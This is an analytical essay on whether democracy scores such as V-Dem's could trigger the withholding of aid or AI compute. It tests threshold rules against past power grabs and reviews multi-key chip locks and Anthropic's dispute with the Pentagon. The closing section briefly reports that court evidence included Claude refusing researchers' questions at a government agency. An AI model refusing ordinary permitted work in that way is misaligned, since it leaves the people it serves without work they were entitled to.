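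*Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices* (Sanyal and Arora, 2022), a working paper for the prime minister's economic advisers, is the fullest statement of India's case against its ratings. It covers Freedom House, V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Its main objections, according to PTI's *EAC-PM Raises Questions on Methodology Used in 3 Global Indices*, are that the ratings rest on the opinions of a tiny group of unknown experts and that some of the questions measure democracy poorly.

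The first objection has some merit, since about 25 anonymous people can change V-Dem's score for a country of 1.4 billion. But publishing their names would mostly help someone who wanted to punish Indian academics for rating their own government. The objection applies equally to the years when the same method gave India high scores.

Sanyal called the influence of Western think tanks a form of neo-colonialism, according to Asianet Newsable, and complained that their indices feed into the World Bank's governance indicators, which he says have a weight of 18 to 20 percent in sovereign credit ratings. A lower credit rating makes government borrowing more expensive. His paper advised the government to ask the World Bank to demand transparency and accountability from the think tanks whose indices it uses, as ANI's *India's rank in global perception indices declined due to shallow, opaque methodologies*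 reported. This is a shrewd approach because India has influence at the World Bank, as a large borrower and shareholder, but none at V-Dem.

Officials were less dismissive among themselves. The government has ministries track about thirty global indices, and The Reporters' Collective's *Revealed When Officials Admitted India's Rule of Law and Democracy Are Failing* describes internal briefing papers from this work. In them, officials conceded that crime remained widespread despite India's good laws, and proposed reviewing those laws. They also suggested moulding the opinions of dissenting citizens, which would raise a survey-based score without changing anything else.

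*On global indices measuring democracy* (Kalia, 2024) reports that by April 2024 India's government was planning its own democracy index. Such an index could be useful to the government even if it didn't convince academics, because a funder whose rule refers only to "recognised institutions", as the EU's conditionality regulation does, would have to explain why an index from New Delhi counts for less than one from Gothenburg. A funder that wanted to keep paying could cite whichever index it preferred.

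The same government was delighted with India's rise from 142nd to 63rd in the World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings between 2014 and 2019, and did not complain about their method. When Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa recalculated the rankings for the Center for Global Development, they found that a change in that method explained most of the rise up to 2017.

The campaign does not seem to have changed the scores. Freedom House still rated India Partly Free in 2025. The campaign may have had more effect on Indian opinion, since a voter who believes the raters are biased will not hold a bad rating against the government.

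### The rater's money and sources

Jaishankar could only criticise Freedom House, but the US government can do more because it was for decades the organisation's largest funder. Freedom House lost much of that money after the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025 and then cancelled thousands of grants. The cuts hit aid groups of every kind, and there is no good evidence that Freedom House's ratings provoked them. The organisation still published its yearly report in 2026 and lowered the US score. But an assessor that loses most of its income has fewer people to check its work, and its next director may be more cautious about criticising the government that cut its funding.

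Assessors also depend on other people's reports. Outside researchers have long relied on the US State Department's annual reports on human rights in almost every country. Scheppele, for instance, cites the 2012 edition, in which the department warned that checks and balances in Hungary seemed to be eroding. The edition published in August 2025 was much shorter and left out whole subjects. The previous edition had listed credible reports of torture and arbitrary killings in El Salvador, but in the new one the department found no credible reports of significant abuses there.

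The Political Terror Scale, which the World Bank has used as a source for its governance indicators, rates countries from 1 to 5 by coding the text of reports from the State Department, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. If the State Department stops describing torture in a country, a coder who follows the instructions will record an improvement. The project publishes a separate score for each source, so a careful user can see when one diverges, but someone who uses only an average will see the country getting slightly better.

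### Ratings that led to reform

Ratings can also lead governments to change their laws. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking, which grades countries on how they deal with it. They found that governments were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and that being placed on its watch list increased the pressure. A country with the lowest grade can lose some US aid, but Kelley and Simmons argue that embarrassment accounts for much of the report's effect.

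*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi et al., 2019) found that governments changed their business rules in response to the World Bank's public *Doing Business* ranking. The Congressional Research Service also notes that many policymakers and analysts credit *Doing Business* with helping to lower the cost of starting a business. This is weaker evidence, since costs might have fallen anyway.

Changing the rules does not always change practice. In 2015, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the permit times in *Doing Business* with surveys that asked firms how long their permits had taken, and found little relation between the two. A ministry can cut the official time for a building permit to ten days while well-connected firms get theirs in two and everyone else waits for months.

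The reforms in these studies also carry little political risk for the leaders who make them. A president will not lose office for making it easier to register a company or for criminalizing trafficking, but could lose it because of independent judges and a fair electoral map. The research on trafficking and business rules is therefore weak evidence about whether a democracy score would influence a leader who is trying to stay in power, and the European Union's experience with Orbán suggests that the influence would be limited.

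### Expert ratings compared with official statistics

False statistics have little effect on V-Dem's ratings because its experts answer from their own knowledge, not from government returns. Corrupting one expert would probably have a limited effect too. If one of five equally trusted experts rates a country two points too high on a scale from 0 to 4, the average rises by 0.4, and V-Dem's model would probably estimate that expert to be less reliable. With three experts, the average rises by 0.67, so ratings are easier to distort for small countries, which tend to have fewer experts. A government can also change who is left to ask by driving critical academics out of the country.

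The staff who run an index are a more tempting target. *Doing Business* also collected answers from many local contributors, but that did not help once a handful of managers had decided on a result. The altered Chinese answer on secured loans was a matter of expert judgement, so it was easier to defend than a changed number of days would have been.

The Frankenstate method works on experts for a while. Freedom House moved Hungary out of its category of consolidated democracies in 2015, five years after Orbán returned to power. Experts eventually notice that a country's courts and elections have changed, but they need time to see how new laws work in practice. A government that moves quickly may be able to make its changes while its ratings are still good.

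Official statistics are easy to falsify but, where someone can run a survey, fairly easy to check. They are reasonable evidence about vaccination but poor evidence about power, because few of the things that matter in a takeover can be counted. Even a countable indicator, such as Hungary's share of tenders with a single bidder, can improve without any real increase in competition for contracts. If the institution that decides whether to withhold support is friendly to the government, it can make gaming unnecessary by changing the test itself, as the US Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) did in 2025.

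### Defences

Audits have the best evidence behind them. In an Indonesian experiment, Benjamin Olken (2007) raised the chance that the government would audit a village road project from 4 percent to 100 percent, and the share of spending that went missing fell by 8 percentage points. In Brazil, where a lottery decided which towns were audited, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent. Road auditors could dig up a road and weigh the gravel. GAVI's auditors checked only paper records, and they missed millions of children wrongly reported as vaccinated. Judicial independence can't be physically measured as a road can, although an auditor could still check whether an index followed its own procedures.

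Machen and colleagues recommended that someone outside the *Doing Business* team carry out audits of that kind. They also wanted written rules, public access to the underlying data, and a ban on sharing the rankings outside the team before the report was final. Each recommendation responds to a past failure. Kim's office could worry about China's rank only because it had seen the draft, and when Djankov brought forward the stricter method that hurt Azerbaijan, staff believed he was breaking a rule but could not find it in writing. The Bank discontinued the report without trying any of these changes.

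Using several indices makes the result harder to corrupt, since a government would have to influence several raters. It would not have exposed the seven-place change to China's ranking, because indices normally disagree by much more than that. Whether a trigger fires also depends on how many indices must agree. For example, a trigger based on the Economist Intelligence Unit, V-Dem and Freedom House removing the United States from their top categories would have fired in 2016 if it required one removal and in 2025 if it required two, but would not have fired yet if it required all three. Indices that share sources and experts also give less protection than the same number of independent ones.

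An assessor could also hide some of what it measures, as an examiner does with exam questions. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer showed in a 2018 theoretical paper that uncertainty about how a principal will weigh different tasks can stop people from working on only one of them. There is little evidence on whether this works with governments. Secrecy would also prevent a target from checking its result, and Liberian journalists could not have caught their officials exaggerating if the MCC had kept its scorecards private. V-Dem publishes its questions and formulas but hides its experts' names so that governments don't know whom to threaten.

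Independent surveys in Africa and staff who spoke up in Washington exposed the gaming in these cases. The *Doing Business* team went to its superiors only after Djankov had left the Bank. He had told the team at a meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would find out if anyone complained. Some of the staff were on short-term contracts and could have lost the right to live in the United States if they lost their jobs.

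## Testing a V-Dem threshold against past power grabs

A score that nobody has tampered with can still be a bad trigger, because it may arrive too late or flag the wrong country. A designer can test for these problems by choosing a rule in advance and applying it to governments that have already dismantled the checks on their power.

### Three rules

- The liberal-democracy rule: refuse every country that V-Dem's newest release does not class as a liberal democracy.
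- The autocracy rule: refuse every country that the newest release classes as an electoral or closed autocracy.
- The falling-score rule: refuse every country whose newest Liberal Democracy Index score is at least 0.10 below its score for any of the three years before.

Under each rule, the refusal lasts until a new release no longer meets the condition.

The falling-score rule resembles the test Nord and colleagues use to list a country as autocratizing, which also requires a total fall of 0.1, but on the Electoral Democracy Index. Their test has no fixed window, so ten years of small falls can qualify. Before 2024, V-Dem's reports compared a country's latest score with its score ten years earlier. An automatic trigger probably needs a window, or a country could stay barred for a decline that ended long ago, but the window need not be three years.

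All three rules share a minimum delay, because each year's scores come out only the following March. An act in late December shows up in the scores after about two and a half months, and an act on New Year's Day after more than fourteen. The average wait is about eight and a half months if power grabs are spread evenly over the year and the experts lower the country's score by the full amount at the first opportunity.

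### Six cases

The table gives the release that would first have triggered each rule and the lag in months from a decisive act. V-Dem opened its data for download in 2016 and published its first annual report in 2017, and a 2018 article introduced the four regime types. For Hungary, Poland and Turkey, most of the dates are therefore the earliest that anyone could have applied the rule.

| Decisive act | Liberal-democracy rule | Autocracy rule | Falling-score rule |
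|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary: new constitution, 18 April 2011 | 2018 at the earliest (about 83) | March 2020 (107) | 2016 at the earliest (about 60), perhaps never |
| Turkey: purge of police and prosecutors, from December 2013 | Already refused | 2018 at the earliest (about 51) | Probably 2016 or 2017 (30 to 40) |
| Poland: new majority fills five Constitutional Tribunal seats, 2 December 2015 | 2018 at the earliest (about 27) | Never | Probably 2017 (about 17) |
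| Tunisia: president suspends parliament, 25 July 2021 | Probably already refused | March 2022 to March 2023 (7 to 19) | March 2022 to March 2023 (7 to 19) |
| South Korea: martial law, 3 December 2024 | 13 March 2025 (3) | Never | March 2024 (9 months before) |
| United States: dismissal of inspectors general, 24 January 2025 | March 2026 (14) | Never | March 2026 (14) |

The autocracy rule would have triggered almost nine years after Hungary adopted its new constitution. V-Dem first classed the country as an electoral autocracy in its March 2020 report, for the year 2019, and later releases moved the change back to 2018. The EU was already arguing over its conditionality regulation when the March 2020 report came out.

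The falling-score rule could have been much quicker, but only if V-Dem had been publishing at the time. In the 2026 data, Hungary's Liberal Democracy Index falls from about 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2025. Nord and colleagues find that the first 0.22 of that drop took Orbán a little over four years. The remaining 0.23 took more than eleven years, or about 0.02 a year, which is only 0.06 over three years. A funder using the rule in 2012 or 2013 would probably have detected the decline. If the funder had adopted it in 2017, Hungary might well have passed, because most of the decline had happened before the baseline was set.

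A government could exploit this by moving slowly. According to Nord and colleagues, a fall like the American one took Serbia's president eight years, and India's and Turkey's leaders about a decade. If each decline had been even, none of the three countries would have lost 0.10 in any three-year period.

Turkey also shows a weakness of the liberal-democracy rule. V-Dem had never classed the country as a liberal democracy, so the rule would already have barred it when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government removed the police and prosecutors who were investigating its ministers for corruption. The rule could not have deterred Erdoğan, because he had no access to lose. By the 2026 release Turkey's score was 0.11, and V-Dem treats its decline as finished because the autocracy is stable. A country whose score stays that low for a few years passes the falling-score rule again, so a designer would have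 to combine that rule with a minimum score.

V-Dem never classed Poland as an autocracy, and voters removed the Law and Justice government in October 2023. Someone who wants to refuse only outright autocracies could say the autocracy rule was right not to trigger. But the European Commission thought the government's treatment of judges serious enough to freeze Poland's EU funds, while a supplier following the autocracy rule would have kept supplying it. A supplier following the liberal-democracy rule would have made the opposite mistake and still refused Poland in March 2026, because V-Dem's release that month classed it as an electoral democracy, more than two years after Donald Tusk took office and the Commission began to release the funds.

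In Tunisia, President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament in July 2021, and had a new constitution in place a year later. Nord and colleagues date Tunisia's largest one-year fall in score to 2022, not 2021, so the full drop appeared only in the March 2023 release, after the new system was in place. The score later recovered slightly because Tunisia held elections again. Nord and colleagues call this a "technical" U-turn, since most parties boycotted the votes and Saied had designed them to legitimise his rule. A funder who took the rising score as a sign of reform would have rewarded him.

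### South Korea's early alarm

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted to end it within about three hours and impeached him eleven days later. V-Dem moved the country from liberal to electoral democracy in its next release, on 13 March 2025, as The Asia Business Daily reported. The 100-day lag is the shortest in the table only because Yoon acted in December.

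The falling-score rule would have fired nine months before South Korea's martial law. V-Dem gave the country 0.73 for 2022 and then, in March 2024, published a score of 0.60 for 2023. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the reasons were the punishment of figures from the previous administration, attacks on gender equality and limits on free expression. The liberal-democracy rule would not have fired then because South Korea still counted as a liberal democracy, according to Blue Roof Politics.

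V-Dem's experts were judging conduct other than martial law, and many countries lose 0.10 without anyone declaring it. The drop may still have been a partial warning, since a president who punishes his predecessors may be more willing to send soldiers into parliament.

South Korea's published score then rose in the year of martial law, to 0.63 in the 2025 report, according to The Korea Times (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *International Assessments of South Korean Democracy* gives the series as 0.73, 0.60 and 0.63. With a one-year window, the falling-score rule would have restored South Korea's access in March 2025, three months after soldiers entered parliament. With a three-year window, the country would have stayed barred, because the rule would have compared its new score with the one for 2021, before Yoon took office, when South Korea still ranked in the world's top 20 and scored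 higher than in 2022.

V-Dem's 2025 report described South Korea's decline as ongoing, but the 2026 report dates the end of that decline to 2023, before martial law. V-Dem again classifies the country as a liberal democracy, with a score of 0.74. Under the liberal-democracy rule, it would have regained access in March 2026. By then Lee Jae Myung, elected in June 2025, had governed for nine months, and KEI's *2025 Year in Review* had reported record public trust in the military, elections and the national government. Nearly all of the refusal would have affected people who had stopped the power grab.

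### The United States, twice

For the United States, the liberal-democracy and falling-score rules would both have been triggered in March 2026, about fourteen months after President Trump dismissed the inspectors general.

Trump's first term is a harder test. Pew Research Center lists V-Dem's current scores for those years, which differ somewhat from those first published. The score fell from 0.85 in 2015 to 0.83 in 2016 and 0.75 in 2017, then stayed at 0.73 or 0.74 until 2020. With these scores, the falling-score rule would have triggered withholding in spring 2018 and ended it in spring 2020, because the baseline had also dropped by then. The United States would have been in good standing on 6 January 2021, when Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his defeat.

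### Counting false alarms

In the 2026 release, 31 of 179 countries are liberal democracies and 92 are autocracies. The liberal-democracy rule would bar the other 148 countries, home to 93 percent of the world's people. The autocracy rule would bar 92, up from 91 in the previous count and 88 in the one before, according to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels* and its article on the 2025 report. V-Dem lists 44 countries in ongoing decline, which is a rough estimate of how many the falling-score rule would bar.

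Whether a refusal is a false alarm depends on the rule's purpose. Refusing China and Russia doesn't catch a new power grab, but few people who want to keep a resource from autocrats would mind. The 56 electoral democracies are a better measure of false alarms. The liberal-democracy rule bars all of them, but V-Dem lists only 12 as in decline. The other 44 include Canada, Ghana and Portugal. Fourteen of the 56 are becoming more democratic, including Brazil, whose courts convicted a former president of attempting a coup.

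The rules also give different results for rich democracies. Among the G7 countries, the liberal-democracy rule bars Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The falling-score rule bars the United States and Italy. Italy's score fell from 0.76 in 2022 to 0.64 in 2025. The autocracy rule bars none of the seven.

The falling-score rule also produces false alarms, because some declines reverse without outside help. Of the 44 countries on V-Dem's list, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have become autocracies. But countries that recover leave the list, so this share overstates how often declining democracies become autocracies. Nord and colleagues report that about 70 percent of autocratization episodes in the current wave eventually reversed. That figure may overstate the rate of false alarms, since some of the reversals came only after democracy had broken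 down.

### Countries near the line

V-Dem marks a country as belonging to a "grey zone" when its range of uncertainty crosses the border between two types.

| Rule | Refused in March 2026 | Possible range | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-democracy | 148 | 138 to 157 | None, but two probably barred beforehand |
| Autocracy | 92 | 84 to 105 | Poland, South Korea, United States |
| Falling-score | About 44 | Depends on window and threshold | Perhaps Hungary |

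The United States is in the grey zone between electoral and liberal democracy and could still be a liberal democracy. France is also in the grey zone and might be only an electoral democracy, although it ranks ninth in the world on the Liberal Democracy Index.

Measurement error is a bigger problem at the autocracy line. Democracy Without Borders lists six countries that crossed it in 2025. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia became autocracies, while Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria became democracies. All six are in the grey zone, so every change this rule would have acted on could be measurement error. Malaysia, Nigeria, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia all have electoral scores that round to 0.50, but the first two pass and the other two fail.

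Mexico's electoral score is 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.055. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 29 percent chance that the true score is above the 0.50 threshold, in which case a withholder who cut Mexico off on this score alone would be making a mistake.

A withholder can allow for this by refusing only autocracies outside the grey zone. That cuts the autocracy rule's list to 84 countries and removes Mexico and Indonesia, but it also lets a country's democracy decline further before the withholder acts. The alternative is to refuse every country that might be an autocracy, which gives a list of 105, including Kenya, Malaysia and Nigeria.

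The falling-score rule involves the same choice. V-Dem keeps a watchlist of countries whose electoral score has fallen by at least 0.075, calls a smaller fall of at least 0.05 a "near miss", and treats any change below 0.05 as noise. Of the ten countries that joined the list of decliners in 2026, four had been on the previous year's watchlist and two had been near misses, so a threshold of 0.05 would have flagged six of them a year earlier. It would not have flagged the United States, whose fall came mostly in one year. This year, eight countries are on the watchlist for decline and 24 are near misses, including Spain and Iceland.

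Choosing a rule therefore means accepting a particular kind of error. The liberal-democracy rule misses no power grabs, but only because it bars most of the world. The autocracy rule raises fewer false alarms but takes effect only after a democracy has broken down. The falling-score rule is the only one aimed at the act of taking power, but its results depend heavily on the period over which the fall is measured, and a government that moves slowly can avoid triggering it.

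### Faster sources

Other yearly indices would hardly help. The Economist Intelligence Unit cut South Korea's democracy score from 8.09 to 7.75 out of 10 after martial law, but only two weeks before V-Dem's release (Kim 2025, *Korea's democracy rated 'flawed' after martial law*).

Event alerts are much quicker. International IDEA's Democracy Tracker, which Nord and colleagues cite on Slovakia and the Dominican Republic, reports monthly on events that affect democracy. ACLED, which records political violence and protest worldwide, updates its data weekly. A rule that fired whenever a president suspended parliament or declared martial law in peacetime would have fired the same day in Tunisia and South Korea. It would not have fired in Hungary or Poland, or over the dismissal of the American inspectors general, because no single event in those cases looked like a coup. The rule would also have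 needed a way to switch off in South Korea, where martial law lasted about six hours.

Some trackers also record smaller steps. By the time of V-Dem's 2026 report, the Trump Action Tracker, run by the British academic Christina Pagel, had listed 2,651 actions and statements and classed 704 of them as directly undermining democracy. Such a list is useful to journalists, but its total can only grow, which makes it a poor trigger. Someone would have to decide which entries matter, and whoever faced the cutoff would attack that person's politics.

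More frequent expert surveys appear to work better in the American case. Bright Line Watch, which surveys US political scientists several times a year, found that their average rating of US democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025. V-Dem's score came out thirteen months later. The Bright Line Watch ratings stayed close to 55 for the rest of the year, which suggests that the February survey didn't just catch a passing mood. But Bright Line Watch covers only the United States, which has many political scientists. V-Dem sometimes struggles to find five experts for a small country once a year. Asking them every month would probably produce fewer answers, and those answers would shift more with the news.

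Outside courts can also be faster than V-Dem. Hungary's lower retirement age for judges took effect in January 2012, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it that November. In 2018 the same court ordered Poland to suspend a similar law about three and a half months after it took effect. Judges also hear the government's side and give reasons, and a score allows for neither. But a court rules on one law at a time and only where it has jurisdiction. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled against Saied's decrees in September 2022, fourteen months after he suspended parliament, and he ignored the ruling. No international court can give a binding ruling on whether an American president has dismantled the checks on his power.

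## Could a democracy score make AI compute keyholders refuse?

A democracy score has no effect until somebody who controls a resource acts on it. The EU and the US Millennium Challenge Corporation can withhold money because they control it. Control of AI compute is more scattered. Chip makers sell the chips, cloud companies and AI developers run them, and a government with money can usually buy or rent what it needs. Several researchers have proposed ways to share control over the chips, which would create keyholders who could refuse, but most of these arrangements have not been put into practice.

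### Locks with several keys

Sastry and colleagues describe a chip with a small extra processor that holds a digital certificate. A regulator renews the certificate periodically, and the chip stops or slows down if the certificate expires. In a version with several keyholders, they suggest the keys could go to regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They wanted to prevent dangerous training runs, and thought the idea might be justified only in extreme scenarios. They also worried that keyholders with a veto would need to know what a job was for, which AI developers may have good reasons to keep secret. A keyholder acting on a democracy score would mainly need to know who the customer was.

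*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design for a lock. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an ordinary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and tops up an allowance. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Someone trying to break the lock would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

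Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing keys, mainly so that a thief cannot unlock everything by stealing one key. He leaves open how the authoriser decides whether to grant a licence, and a democracy score could be one basis for that decision.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more flexible design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. They would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which could see everything going in and out and enforce a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could hold the power to change the rules. A licence could need a signature from any one government in a group, from a majority, or from all of them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*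 (2025), a companion report, argues that this could give states that are falling behind in AI a lasting say over how others use it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four would require developers to get an authority's approval before a training run, and two would require compute providers to check who their customers are.

Most of the technical entries below come from Ansari.

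| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yearly democracy score for nearly every country | V-Dem publishes one every March |
| Records of who rents how many chips | Cloud companies already keep them for billing |
| Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts | Feasible for one company, harder across several |
| Counters of operations on the chip | Present in the H100, but designed for debugging and easy to tamper with |
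| A chip that stops without a fresh licence | Designs only |
| A job that needs several parties' signatures | Designs only |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If they started now, they would reach that point between 2032 and the end of 2034. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts multiparty control in the third phase of its plan for the same reason. Under that plan, states where companies make the most advanced chips would require the feature in every new one. Petrie has also proposed a version of metering that uses the security hardware already on existing chips, which could come sooner but would be easier for a skilled attacker to break.

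Until then, a keyholder is just an organisation that can close an account. Sastry and colleagues expect cloud companies to grant access too freely because they profit from it, and would rather have regulators set the conditions and the companies enforce them. That arrangement works for dangerous training runs, but less well for judging whether the government that appoints the regulators has gone too far.

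### No proposal with a democracy score

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to use a democracy index as the trigger for refusing compute. The closest is *AI amplified democratic backsliding an exploration*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an index of the risk that AI poses to democracy in each country. The index includes ordinary democracy indicators so that, at the same level of AI capability, an authoritarian state gets a worse result than a democracy. It describes risk and does not trigger any refusal. It also leaves out any indicator for which a country has no data. That is reasonable for describing risk, but in a trigger it would let a government improve its result by no longer publishing its worst figure.

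Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups mostly recommends other defences, such as setting rules on what AI systems may help with, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several parties access to the most capable ones. The design below therefore combines parts that people proposed for other purposes.

### From the score to a refused job

Suppose five organisations hold keys to a country's large data centres, and every large computing job needs signatures from three of them.

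1. V-Dem publishes its scores in March and signs the file with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered it.
2. The keyholders, or the chips themselves, read the country's score.
3. They apply a rule fixed in advance, for example that the Liberal Democracy Index must not have fallen by 0.10 within three years.
4. If the country fails, the keyholders stop signing licences for the uses that the rule covers.
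5. They start signing again when a new release meets the condition.

The signature proves only where the number came from. The World Bank managers who improved China's ranking could have signed that too.

A chip's owner controls what information reaches it, so no one else can reliably send it an order to stop. Petrie therefore designed his blocks to run only while they have recent permission. A chip tied to a democracy score would likewise have to require a passing score that expires, because its owner would never deliver a failing one.

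The expiry date is hard to choose because V-Dem publishes only once a year. If each pass lasted exactly twelve months, a release that came two weeks late would stop chips in every country. If it lasted fifteen months, a government that failed in March 2027 could keep using its March 2026 pass until June. If V-Dem lost its funding and stopped publishing, as Polity did, every pass would eventually lapse, so the designer would need to name a substitute index.

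Keyholders who read the score themselves can avoid most of this by signing licences that last a few days. Petrie suggests a period of about that length, so that a broken connection doesn't shut the chips down before someone can repair it. But this is less automatic, because people have to decide every few days not to sign. Petrie and colleagues similarly distinguish between rules about what happens on a chip, which the chip can enforce, and rules about anything it cannot observe, which require an authority's licence. What a president does to the courts falls into the second group.

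The rule also has to say which country's score counts. The time a signal takes to travel from a chip to a trusted landmark can show roughly which country the chip is in. But a ministry can rent chips abroad, so a rule based on location would be easy to avoid. A rule based on the customer needs identity checks, and Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others. A ministry could also buy through a private contractor.

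Deciding which uses to refuse is probably the hardest part. Most of the proposals control training, but a government taking over its courts would more likely use an already trained model, for example to draft laws or search intercepted messages. Refusing new training runs would hardly affect such use. To stop it, the keyholders would have to control the everyday running of models, on the same chips that serve hospitals and students.

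Restoring access is technically easy, since the keyholders only have to sign again. But a new government may still have to wait, because the score can reflect its predecessor's conduct, as in South Korea. The keyholders could be given the power to restore access early, perhaps after an election that outside observers accept, but they could also use that power for a government that had only made promises.

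### How strong the refusal should be

A failing score does not have to stop everything. The table uses the same five keyholders, three of whom must normally sign.

| Strength | What a failing score changes | How a job can still run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | Keyholders sign nothing that the rule covers | It can't until a release passes | Nobody can correct a wrong score |
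| Refusal with an override | Keyholders sign nothing by default | Four of the five vote to lift the refusal | The government has to win only one vote |
| More consents | Each job needs four signatures | Keyholders approve it separately | They must examine every job |
| Delay | Each job waits, say, 60 days | It runs after the wait | A patient government loses little |

Outright refusal is the hardest option to lobby against, but it needs a more reliable score than V-Dem's. A country like Mexico might fail the autocracy rule only because of measurement error, and it would then have no way to get its compute back before V-Dem's next release.

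Under an override, as in the European Commission's 2018 draft of the conditionality regulation, inaction leads to refusal. This helps when the keyholders are timid, but it also concentrates the pressure on a single vote.

Raising the number of consents may require the same four signatures, but the keyholders sign for each job separately, so they can approve a weather model and turn down a police database. How much protection this adds depends on whether the keyholders are independent of each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government has a 60 percent chance of pressuring each of five keyholders into signing, independently of the others. It then has a 68 percent chance of getting at least three signatures, 34 percent of getting at least four and 8 percent of getting all five. If all five answer to the same government, one threat may be enough to make them all sign, and the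 chance stays near 60 percent however many signatures the rule requires.

Requiring more signatures also slows honest users down. If each of five keyholders independently answers a legitimate request 95 percent of the time, a hospital will almost always get at least three signatures, but it will get at least four 98 percent of the time and all five only 77 percent of the time.

V-Dem's score gives early but noisy warnings, so a delay or a higher number of required consents seems a better response than outright refusal, because a mistake would do much less harm. If V-Dem's alarm about South Korea in March 2024 had triggered a 60-day wait for new jobs, Yoon Suk Yeol could not have got one approved on the night he sent soldiers to parliament, while everyone else in the country would only have had to plan ahead. The wait would not have stopped jobs already running.

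### Refusals by country and by finding

Governments and companies already deny AI compute to whole countries, though not because of how democratic they are. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, export rules that sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy advanced chips fairly freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could hardly buy any. The remaining countries faced limits, and Petrie and colleagues note that from 2026 certain data centres there would have needed extensive security measures to run the most advanced models.

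Switzerland, Portugal and Poland were in the middle group with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A rule based on V-Dem scores would have put Switzerland at the top, and by March 2026 a rule that favoured liberal democracies would have moved Canada and the United States out of the top group. The Trump administration announced the framework's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It complained, among other things, that the rules had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. A ranking based on democracy scores would cause the same offence, with more of it among allies.

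OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries where they offer their services. Both lists leave out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea but include Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which V-Dem classes as closed autocracies. The lists follow US law and security policy much more closely than they follow any measure of democracy. They show that a company can easily refuse a whole country, but also that customers there may still get its models another way. When OpenAI began blocking software connections from unsupported countries in July 2024, Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through its own cloud. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are controlled by owners in unsupported countries.

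Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli intelligence unit is closer to an outside trigger. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli and Palestinian outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired a law firm to investigate, found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and said on 25 September that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

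In this case, journalists made the assessment and Microsoft withheld the service. The refusal was narrow, and the rest of Microsoft's business with the ministry continued. Microsoft took 50 days to act, which is much quicker than a yearly index. But according to the Guardian, the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's European servers within days of the first story, so the publicity that led Microsoft to act also gave the target time to leave. Microsoft was also refusing a foreign military, and its own government did not punish it.

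### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US company Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to drop its bans on using its AI model, Claude, in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The US military was already using Claude in classified systems under those terms. On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let his department bar contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

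Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal judge in California struck down the one based on a law about sabotage by an "adversary". The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

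On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the government did not need to show hostile intent. The department had skipped the notice the law requires before such a decision, which the majority called a harmless error. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

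The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would breach its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Department of War said that people could die if a model refused to cooperate mid-operation. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malicious intent too.

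On the majority's reading, a supplier is a risk if it could deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government thinks it needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A keyholder is meant to have that ability. If the ruling stands, the department could probably exclude any supplier that held a key and had a rule for refusing to sign.

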